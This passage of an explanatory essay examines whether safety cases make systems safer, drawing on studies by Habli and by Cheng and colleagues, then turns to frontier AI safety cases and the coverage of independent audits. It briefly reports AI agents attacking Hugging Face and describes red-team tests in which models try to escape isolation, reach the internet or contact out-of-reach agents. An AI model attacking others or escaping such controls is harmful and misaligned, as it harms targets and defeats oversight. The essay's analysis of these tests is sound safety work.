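For the furnace, the record might show that the engineers chose a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, that the factory's workers bear the risk, that nobody consulted them, and that the safety claim doesn't cover harm to neighbours. A regulator who read this would immediately have questions about the workers and the neighbours, but might have none after reading only that the furnace is safe.

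This record is relevant to the acceptability of the risk and the fit of the claim. It doesn't make any premise more likely to be true, since an author could document the limit perfectly and still underestimate the chance of a fire. It also requires less than an ethics argument such as PRAISE, in which the author must defend the limit as well as report it. The main argument for the record is that people cannot dispute a judgement they cannot see. However, officials might set overly strict limits to avoid blame once their names are attached. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring them to also record what would be lost by rejecting a safe system.

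### Do safety cases make systems safer?

All of these proposals assume that a well-written safety case is worth having. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" because so little research has tested that assumption. They are researchers at York, where much of the early work on safety cases took place, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

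They found that the evidence was mostly literature reviews, interviews and reports from successful projects, which they call "little more than detailed anecdotes". They also point out that safety cases almost certainly have some effect, because a company could spend the money on other precautions. The important question is whether a safety case does more good than the alternatives, such as a detailed standard that specifies exactly what engineers in one industry must do.

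Counting accidents is a poor way to find out whether safety cases make systems safer. Suppose that 1% of systems have a serious accident and that safety cases would halve this figure. A trial would need nearly 4,700 systems with safety cases and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody is likely to run such a trial on nuclear plants. Comparing industries doesn't solve the problem either, because the industries that require safety cases tend to be more dangerous.

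Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare rival explanations of how safety cases might work. Writing a case may make engineers understand their system better, or a clear argument may help regulators find mistakes. A more negative theory is that the document gives everyone false confidence and takes time they could have spent on the system.

Researchers could test these explanations without waiting for accidents. They could plant hazards and compare engineers who write a safety case themselves with engineers who receive a finished one from a consultant or a computer program. The first group should notice more of the hazards if the benefit comes from writing, but who wrote the case should matter much less if the benefit comes from reviewing. The Nimrod accident fits either explanation, since the operators didn't help write the case and the reviewers barely read it.

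Interviews provide some support for the idea that writing helps. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people with between six and 25 years of experience in fields such as cars, railways, medical devices and aviation. The participants described the benefits of safety cases and later rated their importance from 1 to 5:

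| Benefit | People who mentioned it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and assessors can communicate more clearly | 7 | 3.86 |
| People think about safety more rigorously | 3 | 3.86 |
| New systems can have a safety argument before there are rules for them | 2 | 3.71 |
| The diagrams are easy to understand | 4 | 3.14 |

One safety analyst explained that documenting an argument made him notice assumptions and ask whether there was evidence for them. Seven of the nine participants recommended starting the case early and updating it often, which agrees with Hawkins's method. Participants had the most difficulty finding their way through large cases, and some worried that manufacturers could overlook or omit aspects of safety.

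Cheng and colleagues collected opinions about safety cases and did not measure safety. They invited 45 people through personal contacts and software safety conferences, and only nine agreed to take part. People who dislike safety cases may have been less likely to accept. The study is more useful for suggesting how safety cases help than for showing that they do.

### Safety cases and audits for frontier AI

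AI companies are adopting safety cases while these questions are still open. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, argues for rethinking AI safety cases in light of how other safety-critical industries use them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover a model's use within the company or its public release.

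OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that OpenAI has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to outside users. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet. Employees later use the model for practical work with broader access, so the premise that it is isolated no longer holds. Approval of a safety case for training, even a sound one, would therefore not certify that the model is safe to release.

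To find ways the system is unsafe, OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated environment, reach the live internet or communicate with agents that should be out of reach. An escape would show that a premise of the safety case is false. A failure to escape is weaker evidence that the premise is true, because a later model might succeed.

OpenAI's named reviewers are its own Safety Advisory Group, which may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may oversee them. Their approval would show that people responsible for the company consider the protections sufficient. Deciding what is sufficient involves judging how much risk outsiders should bear, so OpenAI should publish the risk limits it uses and say who chose them.

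Illinois will require independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. What an auditor's approval certifies will depend on what the auditor examines:

| What the auditor examines | What approval would certify | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company followed its own procedures | The company did what it had promised | Whether the procedures are good enough |
| Whether the safety case is valid and its premises well supported | The auditor judged the case sound | Whether the claim fits the decision, and whether the risk is acceptable |
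| Whether the claim, system description and context fit the decision | The case addresses the right question | Whether the premises are true, and whether the risk is acceptable |

A witness at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry criticised audits of the first kind, telling Lord Cullen that auditors seldom asked the vital question of whether the safety case itself was adequate. A company could pass such an audit every year even if its procedures missed the most serious danger.

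None of the three audits would certify that the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor could check whether the risk is within a legal limit, but legislators or a regulator would have to set that limit, because an accounting or testing firm has no special authority to do so.

Auditors could prevent much of the confusion by stating in each approval which documents they read, which tests they repeated, and which questions they answered or left to others. QinetiQ could not honestly have signed such a statement for the Nimrod.
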